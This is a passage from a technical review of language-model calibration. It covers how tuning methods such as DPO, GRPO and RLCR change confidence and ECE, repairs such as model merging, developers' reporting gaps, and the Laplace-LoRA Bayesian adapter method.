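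| Model | Base | Tuned, with template | Tuned, without template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 63 | 1,630 | 864 |
| Llama-3-8B | 18 | 637 | 108 |
| Qwen3-8B | 92 | 924 | 378 |

Removing the template eliminated 49% of the confident errors that tuning added for Mistral-7B, 66% for Qwen3-8B and 85% for Llama-3-8B. Without the template, the tuned models still made 4.1 to 13.7 times as many confident errors as the base models. These counts don't support Huang and colleagues' conclusion that changes to the weights account for most of the increase.

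The base models' prompts also included an instruction to answer concisely and two worked examples, both with short names as answers. The tuned models without the template received only the question. The missing instruction and examples may therefore have increased or reduced the remaining difference.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues ran a cleaner test, giving each base model and its tuned version the same plain prompt. Average ECE over the six pairs was 0.062 for the base models, 0.193 for the tuned models without the template and 0.220 with it, so the template added only about a sixth of the total increase. Its share may be larger for short written answers than for multiple-choice questions, because the template also affects the wording of a written answer. But the comparison on MMLU shows that tuning damages calibration even when the prompt stays the same.

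### Proposed causes

*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* attributes the difference in calibration to the training loss. Base training and supervised fine-tuning both minimise NLL, which is a proper scoring rule, while DPO's loss is not. In three models from one Mistral-7B series, the base model and the version with only supervised fine-tuning were better calibrated than the version with DPO, which was significantly miscalibrated. The paper measured calibration on the meaning of an answer rather than its exact wording. Even base models with a billion parameters or fewer were well calibrated by this measure, so good calibration does not seem to require a large model.

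However, a proper loss does not guarantee calibration. The classifiers in the previous section became overconfident while minimising NLL on small datasets, and supervised fine-tuning quadrupled the confident errors in the Tülu 3 series. Each stage of such a series changes both the data and the loss, so these comparisons can't isolate the effect of the loss.

Xiao, Hou and colleagues proposed a more specific mechanism, preference collapse, in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025). If 70% of people prefer one of two responses, a model that matched their preferences would choose it 70% of the time, but preference training tends to push the share well above that. Xiao and colleagues argue that this effect carries over to multiple-choice questions, where the model puts nearly all its probability on one option whether or not that option is correct. The surge in confidence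 on GPQA fits this account but doesn't show that preference training was the cause, because the tuned models had also gone through supervised fine-tuning.

Huang and colleagues instead point to growing logit margins, the difference between the largest logit and the next largest. For a preferred response w and a rejected response l, the DPO loss is

loss = log(1 + exp(−βΔ)), with Δ = log[π(w) / π₀(w)] − log[π(l) / π₀(l)]

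Here π is the probability the model assigns to a response during training, π₀ is the probability it assigned before DPO began, and β is a positive constant. The loss has the same form as the two-label loss in the previous section, so training never stops pushing up the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one.

In the Tülu 3 series, the margin at the first token of an answer rose from 1.26 in the base model to 1.47, 1.78 and 2.02 over the three later stages, and confident errors rose with it. The mathematical argument is weaker than this evidence, because a larger Δ does not necessarily widen the margin between candidate answers to an unrelated factual question. It means that the preferred response has gained probability relative to the rejected one, which can happen simply because the rejected response has become less likely.

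To test the idea, Huang and colleagues used DPO to train an already tuned Mistral-7B for ten passes over 3,000 preference pairs, with and without a cap on βΔ. The cap was lower for prompts where the model had been less certain before this training. With ordinary DPO, the first-token margin rose from 3.61 after the first pass to 4.51 after the tenth, and ECE rose from 0.282 to 0.410. With the cap, the margin stayed below 3.8 and accuracy held at about 47.6%, whereas accuracy fell to 42.9% with ordinary DPO. After eight passes, the capped model made 1,559 confident errors, 35% fewer than the 2,409 with ordinary DPO.

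Even with the cap, ECE rose from 0.279 to 0.363 while accuracy and the first-token margin barely changed, so something other than that margin must have contributed. After a single pass, the cap made almost no difference, with 1,591 confident errors instead of 1,630.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that tuned models are also more overconfident in an answer when it appears in their own turn than when it appears in the user's message. They showed models a question and an answer in each of these positions, then asked for confidence in the answer. They measured confidence in three ways: from the probability of the word "true", from a stated percentage, and from a choice of phrases between "very low" and "very high". On MMLU, average confidence was 16, 18 and 27 percentage points higher, respectively, when the answer appeared in the model's turn, and ECE was 0.10, 0.18 and 0.26 higher.

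This happened even though the models had not chosen most of these answers. The experimenters inserted each of the four options separately, so three out of four were wrong. Confidence in the four should add up to 100%, but the average total was between 198% and 315% when the options appeared as the model's own answers, and between 135% and 243% when they appeared as the user's. GPT-5.2, a proprietary OpenAI model, was also 8 to 22 points more confident in answers that appeared in its own turn.

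The wording of the prompts also changed slightly, for example from "your answer" to "the answer", so the effect may not come entirely from the answer's position. The effect also cannot explain the rise in ECE when researchers read confidence directly from the option probabilities, because the model has not yet given an answer. It is an additional problem for methods that ask a chatbot to judge its own reply.

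### Repairs and their costs

When a model is asked for its confidence, the simplest way to improve calibration is to present its answer as though the user had supplied it, which requires no training. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that this lowered average ECE on arithmetic problems, questions about common misconceptions, and MMLU questions with and without listed options. The gain varies a lot, however. When models stated their confidence as a percentage on MMLU, ECE fell by 0.35 for Qwen3-30B but only 0.02 for Llama-3.1-70B.

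Xiao and colleagues adjust the weights to improve calibration by training the model further on questions and answers from a particular field, such as medicine. One version of this calibration-aware fine-tuning trains only on the answers, and another also trains on the text of the questions. Across several models, it reduced ECE from 0.142–0.201 to 0.024–0.065 while preserving or improving performance. Training on multiple-choice questions caused overconfidence in the previous section, but these models start out overconfident, so the loss on questions they get wrong can lower their confidence before overfitting raises it again.

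Xiao and colleagues define a threshold as the highest accuracy that a model can reach with an ECE of zero. Models below the threshold are in the calibratable regime, where they can become perfectly calibrated without losing accuracy, and models above it are in the non-calibratable regime, where ECE must be greater than zero. Xiao and colleagues also prove that, for any given accuracy, some model has an ECE of at most twice the distance between that accuracy and the threshold. If the threshold were 60%, for example, some model with 55% accuracy would have an ECE of no more than 0.10.

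For models that further fine-tuning has pushed past the threshold, the algorithm adds a penalty on expected calibration error (ECE) to the loss. It alternates between sorting the training questions into bins by the model's current confidence and updating the weights.

The two regimes make more sense as a description of what fine-tuning tends to achieve than as evidence that the non-calibratable regime is a general limit on calibration. Mean replacement, which gives every answer the same confidence, brings top-answer ECE to zero at any accuracy. In fine-tuning, extra training beyond some point increases both accuracy and overconfidence, and correcting this requires penalising ECE or adjusting the confidences afterwards.

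Model merging needs no further training at all. Hu, Minixhofer and Collier mix the weights of the base and tuned models. In its simplest form, the merged weights are

θ = (1 − λ) · θ_base + λ · θ_tuned

where λ = 0 gives the base model and λ = 1 the tuned one. Their main results use a variant that interpolates along an arc instead of a straight line. The table gives some of these for Gemma-3-12B. IFEval measures how often a model follows explicit instructions, such as a required length, and a higher score on ToxiGen means less toxic output.

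| λ | MMLU-Pro accuracy (%) | MMLU-Pro ECE | IFEval (%) | ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base) | 42.4 | 0.024 | 19.4 | 43.2 |
| 0.5 | 44.1 | 0.265 | 47.5 | 43.3 |
| 0.7 | 43.2 | 0.352 | 55.5 | 54.6 |
| 0.9 | 41.4 | 0.430 | 76.2 | 58.2 |
| 1 (tuned) | 39.8 | 0.533 | 77.1 | 86.4 |

An even mix of the base and tuned models is more accurate on MMLU-Pro than either one and has half the ECE of the tuned model, but it loses 30 points on IFEval and the whole safety gain from tuning. With λ = 0.9, the merged model follows instructions almost as well as the tuned model, but ECE falls by only a fifth and about two thirds of the safety gain disappears. Hu, Minixhofer and Collier point out that a merged model is no less safe than the base model, which anyone can already download. However, a company that replaced its tuned model with one of these merged models would still be deploying a less safe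 model.

Merging did better on Llama-3.1-8B. With λ = 0.7, ECE on GPQA fell from 0.320 to 0.065. Accuracy was 33.0%, higher than both the tuned model's 29.1% and the base model's 31.5%. With λ = 0.9, ECE on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, fell from 0.198 to 0.074 and accuracy rose slightly.

They prefer merging to temperature scaling because it needs no labelled examples for each task and can raise accuracy. But unlike temperature scaling, merging may weaken a model's instruction-following or safety while improving its confidence estimates on a multiple-choice test.

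### Calibration in developers' reports

Developers have mostly stopped publishing the comparison that OpenAI made for GPT-4. In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) reviewed the technical reports and model cards of nine model families: GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2, Llama 3, Qwen3, Gemma 3, GPT-OSS and OLMo 3. All nine report results on dozens of capability and safety benchmarks, but none reports a calibration result. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense call their review illustrative rather than exhaustive and say they may have missed isolated cases.

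One proposal is that every benchmark result include a calibration score and that reviewers treat its absence as a flaw. This would take little extra work for multiple-choice, short-answer, mathematics and coding tests, which already mark each answer right or wrong. The developer would only have to record the model's confidence in each answer and state how it was obtained. Longer free-form answers are harder because researchers haven't agreed on what counts as a correct answer or as the model's confidence in it.

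## One model trained by supervised, preference and reinforcement learning

In *Know When You're Wrong*, Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on the same seven tasks in three ways: supervised fine-tuning, DPO, and group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning. This comes closer to isolating the effect of the training loss than comparing released models does.

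BoolQ, AG News, HellaSwag and CommonsenseQA (multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge) are the four classification tasks. The others need written answers. They are GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and TriviaQA, which was used once with retrieved documents and once without. Each task had 5,000 training examples, and training ran for 1,600 steps with each method.

For classification, Xie and colleagues used the rescaled probability of the chosen label as confidence. For written answers, they asked the model whether its own answer was correct and used the probability of "Yes" divided by the combined probability of "Yes" and "No". The training data for all three methods included such yes-or-no questions.

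### What each objective rewards

Supervised fine-tuning lowers the negative log-likelihood of the labelled output. GRPO samples a group of answers to each question, gives each a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, and makes the answers that score above the group's average more likely. DPO raises the probability of a preferred response relative to a rejected one.

The yes-or-no question shows how the objectives differ. Suppose 70% of a model's answers to some type of question are right, and the model can't tell which. Let c be the probability it gives to "Yes". Supervised fine-tuning minimises

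−0.7 log c − 0.3 log(1 − c)

which is lowest at c = 0.7, because NLL is a proper scoring rule. In GRPO, the expected reward is

0.7c + 0.3(1 − c) = 0.3 + 0.4c

which is highest at c = 1. Answering "Yes" every time earns 0.7 on average, while answering "Yes" 70% of the time earns only 0.58.

In DPO, 70% of the pairs prefer "Yes" and 30% prefer "No". The loss is then lowest when the log-odds of "Yes", log(c / (1 − c)), have risen above their starting value by

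log(0.7 / 0.3) / β

Xie and colleagues set β to 0.05, so the rise is about 17, which multiplies the odds of "Yes" by about 23 million. A model that started undecided would become almost certain of "Yes". Training may stop long before this point, but it moves the model in that direction. A temperature of 20 would bring c back to 0.7. No temperature could do the same at GRPO's optimum, where c is exactly 1.

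### Results on the seven tasks

The table gives averages over the seven tasks, with ECE computed from ten equal-count bins.

| Training | Accuracy (%) | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (Qwen3-4B-Instruct) | 78.2 | 0.163 | 0.806 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 82.0 | 0.034 | 0.879 |
| GRPO | 80.6 | 0.135 | 0.809 |
| DPO | 81.3 | 0.117 | 0.785 |

Only supervised fine-tuning clearly improved both ECE and AUROC. ECE fell by 12.9 percentage points while accuracy rose by 3.8, so most of the improvement came from better confidence estimates. Among the least confident tenth of BoolQ answers, for example, the original model had a mean confidence of 0.94 and an accuracy of 55%. After supervised fine-tuning, they were 0.61 and 58%.

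DPO gave better uncertainty estimates than GRPO or the original model when measured by ECE, but the worst of the four models when measured by AUROC. Xie and colleagues attribute DPO's lower ECE to its higher accuracy, but the results for each task show that accuracy is only part of the explanation. Each arrow points from the original model to the one trained with DPO.

| Task | Accuracy (%) | ECE | AUROC |
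|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 84.4 → 89.2 | 0.149 → 0.105 | 0.817 → 0.761 |
| CommonsenseQA | 78.2 → 81.8 | 0.196 → 0.172 | 0.803 → 0.803 |
| AG News | 85.6 → 89.5 | 0.132 → 0.101 | 0.750 → 0.751 |
| HellaSwag | 79.6 → 89.4 | 0.182 → 0.100 | 0.809 → 0.850 |
| GSM8K | 92.5 → 93.8 | 0.069 → 0.047 | 0.773 → 0.629 |
| TriviaQA | 54.2 → 53.3 | 0.255 → 0.172 | 0.829 → 0.851 |
| TriviaQA with documents | 72.7 → 72.0 | 0.158 → 0.123 | 0.863 → 0.850 |

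On the four classification tasks, ECE fell by less than accuracy rose, so higher accuracy accounts for the whole improvement. On both versions of TriviaQA, however, ECE improved even though accuracy fell slightly. The model's confidence there was nearly always close to 0 or 1, both before and after DPO, but DPO changed the point at which it jumped from one to the other. Before DPO, the fourth-lowest tenth of TriviaQA answers had a mean confidence of 0.98 and an accuracy of 34%. Afterwards, the corresponding tenth had a confidence of 0.00 and an accuracy of 27%, so the gap was smaller but the estimate was still poor.

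Nearly all of the average fall in AUROC comes from GSM8K, since gains and losses on the other six tasks cancel almost exactly. The way Xie and colleagues built the DPO pairs may have contributed to the fall. For GSM8K and TriviaQA problems, the rejected response was an empty string, so these pairs taught the model only to prefer a right answer to no answer. Developers normally pair two competing answers, and the result may not hold for models trained that way.

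GRPO left AUROC almost unchanged but pushed most confidences close to 1. On BoolQ, nine of the ten bins had a mean confidence that rounded to 1.000, although accuracy rose from 72% in the lowest of the nine to 99% in the highest. The order of the confidences was still informative, so temperature scaling, which Xie and colleagues don't include as a baseline, might have removed much of the ECE.

They do show why the scale of the confidences matters in practice. In one test, the model answered TriviaQA questions from memory and looked up documents only when its confidence was below a threshold. Raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the share of questions looked up from 25% to 31% for the original model and from 2% to 84% for the supervised model. With a threshold of 0.7, the supervised model looked up 58% of questions and got 95% of the accuracy gain it would get from looking up every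 question. At about 20% lookups, the two models got similar shares of their maximum gain, 42% for the supervised model and 44% for the original, so the supervised model's main advantage was that an operator could control the number of lookups.

### Reinforcement learning on verifiable answers

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards uses software to check each of a model's answers against a known solution. It is a standard way to train models that write out their reasoning before answering. In *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues compared it with supervised fine-tuning on Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. Models trained with GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, were about 3 points more accurate on average, but those trained with supervised fine-tuning had lower ECE in every comparison.

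On CommonsenseQA, GRPO lowered the 4-billion-parameter model's ECE from 0.210 to 0.170, while accuracy rose from 77.0% to 81.8%. Mean confidence, estimated as accuracy plus ECE, rose from about 98% to 99%. As with DPO on the classification tasks, the whole improvement in ECE came from higher accuracy.

Yaldiz and colleagues also sampled 64 outputs per question from the original models and found almost no moderately confident ones that reinforcement learning could have favoured. Depending on the model and dataset, between 94.6% and 99.9% of outputs gave the final answer a probability above 0.99, whether or not it was right. Once the written reasoning has reached a conclusion, the final token mostly repeats it, so its probability is a poor indicator of whether the reasoning is sound. The supervised models answered directly, without written reasoning, so the difference in ECE reflects both the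 training objective and the point at which the researchers measured confidence.

Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO and tracked its confidence on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition maths problems, as training progressed. Mean confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and its variance fell from 0.006 to about 0.001. Over five maths benchmarks, accuracy rose from 49.0% to 60.4% and ECE again improved, from 0.311 to 0.248. But the model became worse at separating its right answers from its wrong ones, with AUROC falling from 0.796 to 0.749.

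The exact ECE values that Ma and colleagues report are doubtful. With a mean confidence of 0.98 and an accuracy of 42.5% on AIME 2024, ECE should be at least 0.55, the difference between the two, but they report 0.370. They may have computed confidence differently for the ECE than for the mean. They also report that overconfidence rose from 0.312 to 0.362, measured by a version of ECE that counts only the overconfident bins. By their definition, this score is part of ECE and can't exceed it.

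Ma and colleagues attribute the rise in confidence to the reward, whose expected value is the total probability of all correct responses. They argue that every optimum puts all the probability on a single response, but a model that divides all its probability among several correct responses gets the same expected reward. In both cases, the model gives the correct final answer to a training question a probability of 1, however hard the question is. It may then be just as certain of its wrong answers to new questions.

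### Adding a scoring rule to the reward

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, changed the reward itself. In their method, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), the model reasons, answers and then states a confidence c. With a equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

a − (c − a)²

With a stated confidence of 0.9, a right answer receives a reward of 0.99 and a wrong one receives −0.81. The subtracted term is the Brier score, so if an answer has a probability p of being right, the best confidence to state is p. The expected reward is then p − p(1 − p) = p², which is highest for the answer most likely to be right. For example, the expected reward is 0.36 when p = 0.6 and 0.09 when p = 0.3.

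Some proper scoring rules would fail here. With NLL in place of the Brier score, an answer with p = 0.6 and a stated confidence of 0.6 would get an expected reward of 0.6 − 0.673 = −0.073. A wrong answer with a confidence of zero would get 0, so the model could gain by answering wrongly on purpose. Damani and colleagues prove that the method works with bounded scoring rules, given a suitable weight on correctness, but NLL is unbounded.

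They trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs, and removed some of the needed paragraphs from two thirds of the questions. Other groups have since repeated the comparison on other tasks, including Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026), who trained each method with three random seeds in *Beyond Verbalized Confidence*. In the table, each arrow points from a model rewarded only for correctness to one trained with RLCR. All the models included their confidence in the text of their responses.

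| Source | Model and task | Accuracy (%) | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damani and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B, HotpotQA | 63.0 → 62.1 | 0.37 → 0.03 | 0.50 → 0.69 |
| Ma and colleagues | Qwen3-8B, maths | 57.4 → 56.5 | 0.372 → 0.139 | 0.532 → 0.753 |
| *CALIBER* | Cohere 7B, maths | 78.9 → 78.6 | 0.211 → 0.092 | 0.502 → 0.753 |
| *CALIBER* | Cohere 30B, maths | 83.3 → 82.6 | 0.162 → 0.029 | 0.528 → 0.807 |
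| Fan and colleagues | Qwen3-8B, maths | 70.6 → 68.2 | 0.199 → 0.159 | 0.775 → 0.831 |
| Fan and colleagues | Qwen3-8B, code | 58.1 → 55.3 | 0.182 → 0.075 | 0.753 → 0.815 |
| *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* | Qwen3-8B, maths | 64.2 → 65.3 | 0.315 → 0.145 | 0.732 → 0.824 |

RLCR improved both ECE and AUROC in all seven comparisons. Accuracy fell in six of them, by 0.3 to 2.8 points, and rose in the other. The drop in accuracy can be larger than the table shows. In the tests by Ma and colleagues, merely asking the GRPO model to state a confidence lowered its accuracy from 60.4% to 57.4%. RLCR's accuracy was 3.9 points below the 60.4% figure.

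Some of the gains in ECE are less impressive than they look, because the original models stated near-certainty for almost every answer. The Cohere 7B model's ECE of 0.211, for example, equals its error rate, and mean replacement would reduce this ECE to zero. On HotpotQA, RLCR's stated confidences were only modestly informative, with a Brier score of 0.21 compared with 0.235 for a constant equal to its accuracy. On six other datasets, RLCR's average ECE was 0.21, compared with 0.46 for the model rewarded only for correctness.

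Ma and colleagues tried to avoid the loss of accuracy with DCPO, a method that rewards the two parts of a response separately. It rewards the reasoning and answer tokens for correctness, and penalises the confidence tokens by the absolute difference between c and a target. The target mixes the correctness of the individual answer with the success rate of all sampled answers to the question. On the five maths benchmarks, DCPO matched GRPO's accuracy, scoring 60.8%, and had an ECE of 0.128.

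Fan and colleagues confirmed DCPO's accuracy in their own runs but not its calibration. On maths, its ECE was 0.217, no better than GRPO's 0.199. One reason may be that DCPO penalises the absolute distance between the confidence c and its target. Suppose 70% of the answers to a question are right, the model can't distinguish them from the wrong ones, and the target weights its two parts equally. The target is then 0.85 for a right answer and 0.35 for a wrong one. The average penalty is 0.21 at the true value, c = 0.70, but only 0.15 at c = 0.85. A squared penalty would be lowest at 0.70.

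*CALIBER* uses squared penalties and has the model state one confidence before reasoning and another after answering. The target for the first is the model's success rate on the question, and for the second it is whether the given answer is correct. With the 7B model, the second confidence had an ECE of 0.028 and an AUROC of 0.806, both better than RLCR's, and accuracy was 78.0%. With the 30B model, ECE was 0.022, compared with 0.029 for RLCR. That difference means little on 1,000 test problems, which the researchers also used to choose the best checkpoint for each method.

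The same experiments produced a real example of nearly constant confidence. One rival method, in which the model outputs its confidence only before reasoning, had an ECE of 0.023 with the 30B model, almost the best of all. Its AUROC was 0.508, and its Brier score was 0.143, almost exactly the score for a constant confidence equal to its accuracy.

Reinforcement learning can also leave a model stating too few different confidence values. A model learns only from the confidences it states, and before training, Qwen3-8B and two other models stated a value below 0.5 in fewer than 5% of responses. According to *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, RLCR lowered Qwen3-8B's ECE during training without raising its AUROC, because the model kept using a few high values.

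The proposed remedy, CalibSFT, is a round of supervised fine-tuning before RLCR. It trains the model on its own responses, with new confidence targets balanced across the whole range. The model learns to state low confidence after wrong answers, but it learns the reasoning only from right ones. On maths, this lowered ECE from 0.145 to 0.086 and raised AUROC from 0.824 to 0.863 and accuracy from 65.3% to 67.2%.

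### Token probability and stated confidence

Some of the apparent benefit of these methods depends on how researchers measure the model's confidence. Damani and colleagues also computed the average token probability of the answers from the model rewarded only for correctness. On HotpotQA, this average had an AUROC of 0.72, compared with 0.69 for RLCR's stated confidence. The average's ECE was 0.36, but much of that error probably came from its scale, which a recalibration curve could correct.

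Fan and colleagues changed how confidence is read from the models without retraining them. A model that states "0.9" has also given some probability to other digits, so they replaced the stated number with the average over all the digits, weighted by their probabilities. On maths, this raised AUROC from 0.775 to 0.864 for GRPO and from 0.831 to 0.852 for RLCR. GRPO therefore ranked its answers worse than RLCR by stated confidence but slightly better by the weighted average. ECE barely changed, at 0.192 for GRPO and 0.163 for RLCR.

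Fan and colleagues then trained this kind of confidence estimate directly. Their method, CREDO, calculates confidence from the relative probability of two reserved tokens and fits it by ordinary gradient descent on the squared error. In one maths run, it had an accuracy of 75.3%, an ECE of 0.094 and an AUROC of 0.933, so better confidence estimates did not lower accuracy.

Token probabilities also depend on the text that comes before the answer. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, tested this on all 20 combinations of five open models and four question-answering datasets. They asked each model for its best guess and the probability that the guess was right. They kept the answer, the stated confidence and the marking fixed, and computed the answer's mean token probability after three different prompts. The table gives averages over the 20 combinations.

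| Source of confidence | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Stated by the model | 0.433 | 0.702 |
| Token probability, after the bare question and "Answer:" | 0.309 | 0.568 |
| Token probability, with "Answer:" moved into the model's turn | 0.297 | 0.549 |
| Token probability, after the original request for a guess and a probability | 0.308 | 0.757 |

Stated confidence had a higher AUROC than token probability after the bare question but a lower one after the original request. The signal with the higher AUROC differed between these two prompts in 13 of the 20 combinations, and the confidence intervals supported 8 of these differences. The signal with the lower ECE differed in 8 combinations, all supported by the intervals.

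The average ECE of token probability was almost the same after both prompts, but the errors were in opposite directions. After the bare question, mean token probability was 0.149, and it was below accuracy in 18 of the 20 combinations. After the original request, it was 0.732, and it was above accuracy in all 20. Low token probabilities are close to the accuracy of a model that is usually wrong, so which prompt gave the lower ECE depended largely on the model's accuracy.

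The instruction's wording mattered more than the answer's position. Merely asking for a short guess, without mentioning confidence, made token probability slightly better than stated confidence by average AUROC. Kim and Kang also found that a recalibration curve fitted after one prompt did not carry over to the other. A company that uses confidence to withhold doubtful answers should therefore set its threshold with the same prompt it uses in practice.

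The prompt mattered less when the models saw multiple-choice options and answered with a letter. Changing it shifted the difference in AUROC between the two signals by only 0.043 on average and never changed which signal was better. The difference in ECE shifted by at most 0.057 for four of the five models. For Qwen3.5-9B, it shifted by 0.148 on one dataset and 0.343 on the other, so even the probability of a single letter can depend heavily on the prompt.

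## Laplace approximation over the adapters of Llama-2-7B

Laplace-LoRA estimates how uncertain the adapter's weights are after ordinary fine-tuning, whereas the methods in the previous section change the training objective. Yang, Robeyns and colleagues introduced it in *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* and tested it mainly on Llama-2-7B, Meta's open 7-billion-parameter model. *Scalable Bayesian Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Language Models* (2025) describes it as the first method to estimate uncertainty in LoRA layers.

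The paper's tests have been as influential as its method. Samplawski and colleagues trace the standard evaluation protocol for Bayesian adapters to these tests. *BLoB* (2024), for example, used the same model and the same six datasets. Its own run of Laplace-LoRA gave uneven results, however, with an ECE of 4% on one dataset and 33% on another.

### From a point estimate to a posterior

The Laplace approximation replaces the posterior with a normal distribution centred on the trained weights. The idea dates from the 18th century, and David MacKay applied it to neural networks in 1992. *Laplace Redux* (Daxberger, Kristiadi and colleagues, 2021) sets out the modern version, which Laplace-LoRA follows.

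Let θ be the list of all adapter weights. Before seeing any data, the method assumes that each weight comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1/λ. The number λ is the prior precision, and a large value means that the weights are probably small. Up to a constant, the negative logarithm of the posterior is then

L(θ) = −Σₙ log p(yₙ | xₙ, θ) + (λ/2)‖θ‖²

The sum is the ordinary training loss, and the other term is weight decay. Fine-tuning with weight decay therefore looks for the lowest point of L, which is the MAP estimate θ̂. Near this point, L is approximately a parabola:

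L(θ) ≈ L(θ̂) + ½ (θ − θ̂)ᵀ H (θ − θ̂)

H is the matrix of second derivatives of L at θ̂, and it measures how sharply L curves in each direction. There is no first-order term because the slope is zero at the lowest point. The posterior is proportional to exp(−L), so with L replaced by the parabola it becomes a normal distribution:

p(θ | D) ≈ N(θ̂, Σ), with Σ = H⁻¹

The posterior is narrow in directions where L rises steeply, because the data determine the weights well there, and wide in flat directions, where many different weights fit almost equally well.

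The weights in the experiments did not quite minimise L. The point estimate that Yang and colleagues call MAP is really a maximum likelihood estimate, because they set weight decay to zero. They also stopped training after a fixed number of steps. The method ignores the remaining slope of L and centres the distribution on these weights anyway.

The exact H of a neural network can have negative curvature in some directions, in which case its inverse isn't a valid covariance matrix. The usual replacement is F + λI, where F is the Fisher information and I the identity matrix. With two answer options,

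F = Σₙ pₙ(1 − pₙ) jₙjₙᵀ

Here pₙ is the probability of the correct option for training example n, and jₙ lists how much the difference between the two logits changes with each adapter weight.

The method can correct overconfidence because the posterior widens as the model becomes almost certain of its training answers. The factor pₙ(1 − pₙ) shrinks and the loss flattens. The factor is 0.16 for a training example with a probability of 0.8 but only 0.02 at 0.98. Suppose that one weight adds directly to the logit difference of 100 training examples, and that λ is 1. The posterior variance of this weight is 1/17 ≈ 0.06 if all the probabilities are 0.8 and 1/2.96 ≈ 0.34 if they are all 0.98. The symmetric distribution is a crude fit when the model is almost certain, because the loss is flat only towards larger logits and rises steeply in the other direction.

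### Compressing the curvature

Yang and colleagues count roughly 6 million weights in rank-8 adapters for Llama-2-7B. F would therefore have about 36 trillion entries and take up 144 terabytes at four bytes per entry. Laplace-LoRA uses a compressed form of F called Kronecker-factored approximate curvature (KFAC), which *Adapting the Linearised Laplace Model Evidence for Modern Deep Learning* (2022) credits with making the Laplace approximation practical for modern networks.

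KFAC ignores correlations between weights in different layers. Within a layer, let a be the list of inputs and g the gradient of the log-probability with respect to the layer's outputs. With n training examples, KFAC approximates the layer's block of F as

F_layer ≈ n · E[aaᵀ] ⊗ E[ggᵀ]

where E is an average over examples. The Kronecker product ⊗ multiplies every entry of one matrix by the whole of the other, so two small matrices stand in for one very large one. Laplace-LoRA treats the adapter matrices A and B as separate layers, and so it also ignores correlations between A and B.

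One of the two factors is still too large. For a matrix A with 8 rows and 4,096 columns, E[ggᵀ] has only 64 entries, but E[aaᵀ] has 16.8 million, as many as the original weight matrix that LoRA was meant to avoid copying. Yang and colleagues keep only the ten strongest directions of the large factor, which takes 40,960 numbers. They update these directions as each new example arrives, so they never need to store the full matrix. *Bayesian Entropy-based Reordering for Calibrated Diffusion Language Models* (2026) uses the same kind of curvature approximation on a model without fine-tuned adapters.

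Fitting the posterior adds little to the memory and time that fine-tuning needs. It raised memory use by 1% to 5%, and it raised running time by 2% to 14% even though the researchers recomputed the curvature ten times during training. Prediction takes more computation because the method needs the gradients of the logits for every test question.

### From the posterior to a confidence

An obvious way to make predictions would be to draw adapters from the normal distribution and run the model with each. Daxberger and colleagues report that this can work poorly with Fisher curvature. The distribution is wide in flat directions, so a draw may land far from θ̂, where the parabola no longer describes the real network. Laplace-LoRA instead uses a linearised model, in which the logits f change in proportion to the weights:

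f(x, θ) ≈ f(x, θ̂) + J(x)(θ − θ̂)

J(x) contains the gradients of the logits for question x. The Fisher information is the exact curvature of this simplified model's loss, so the posterior and the predictions are consistent with each other. *Scalable Bayesian Inference in the Era of Deep Learning* (2024) traces this argument to work from 2019 and 2021.

A linear function of normally distributed weights is itself normally distributed. The logits for question x therefore have the mean f(x, θ̂), which is what the fine-tuned model computes anyway, and the covariance

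Λ = J(x) Σ J(x)ᵀ

For a question with four options, Λ is only a 4 × 4 matrix. The method samples logits from this distribution, converts each sample into probabilities with the softmax, and averages the probabilities. The result is the Bayesian model average, which requires no further runs of the language model.

Suppose a question has two options and the fine-tuned model computes a logit difference of 4, which gives a confidence of 0.98. If the standard deviation of this difference is also 4, about one draw in six favours the other option, and averaging over the draws lowers the confidence to 0.82.

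For two options, the average is close to the result of dividing the logit difference by

√(1 + πs²/8)

where s is its standard deviation. Laplace-LoRA therefore acts much like temperature scaling with a separate temperature for each question, about 2.7 in the example. If s were the same for every question, the two methods would be nearly identical. Any advantage over a single well-chosen temperature has to come from s being larger on the questions where the model is more overconfident.

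The covariance between logits also affects confidence. If two logits each have a variance of 10 and a correlation of 0.9, they mostly rise and fall together, so their difference has a variance of only 2. Treating them as independent would give a variance of 20 and make the confidence far too low. Yang and colleagues compared sampling from the full covariance with three shortcuts that ignore these correlations. Full sampling had the highest accuracy and one of the lowest NLLs on each dataset.

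### Choosing the prior precision

The remaining unknown is λ. A small λ gives a wide posterior and low confidence, while a large one leaves the fine-tuned model's confidence almost unchanged. Laplace-LoRA can choose λ from the training data alone by maximising the marginal likelihood, the probability of the training answers averaged over all weights that the prior allows. With P adapter weights, the Laplace approximation gives

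log p(D | λ) ≈ log p(D | θ̂) + (P/2) log λ − (λ/2)‖θ̂‖² − ½ log det(F + λI)

A very large λ scores badly because it makes the fitted weights improbable. A very small λ also scores badly, because the prior spreads its probability over a huge range of weights, most of which fit the data poorly. Yang and colleagues use 100 steps of gradient ascent to search for the best value between these extremes.

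Temperature scaling needs held-out examples, which are hard to spare when a dataset has only a few hundred questions. The marginal likelihood doesn't need them, but it is only as good as the approximations used to compute it.

### Results on six tasks

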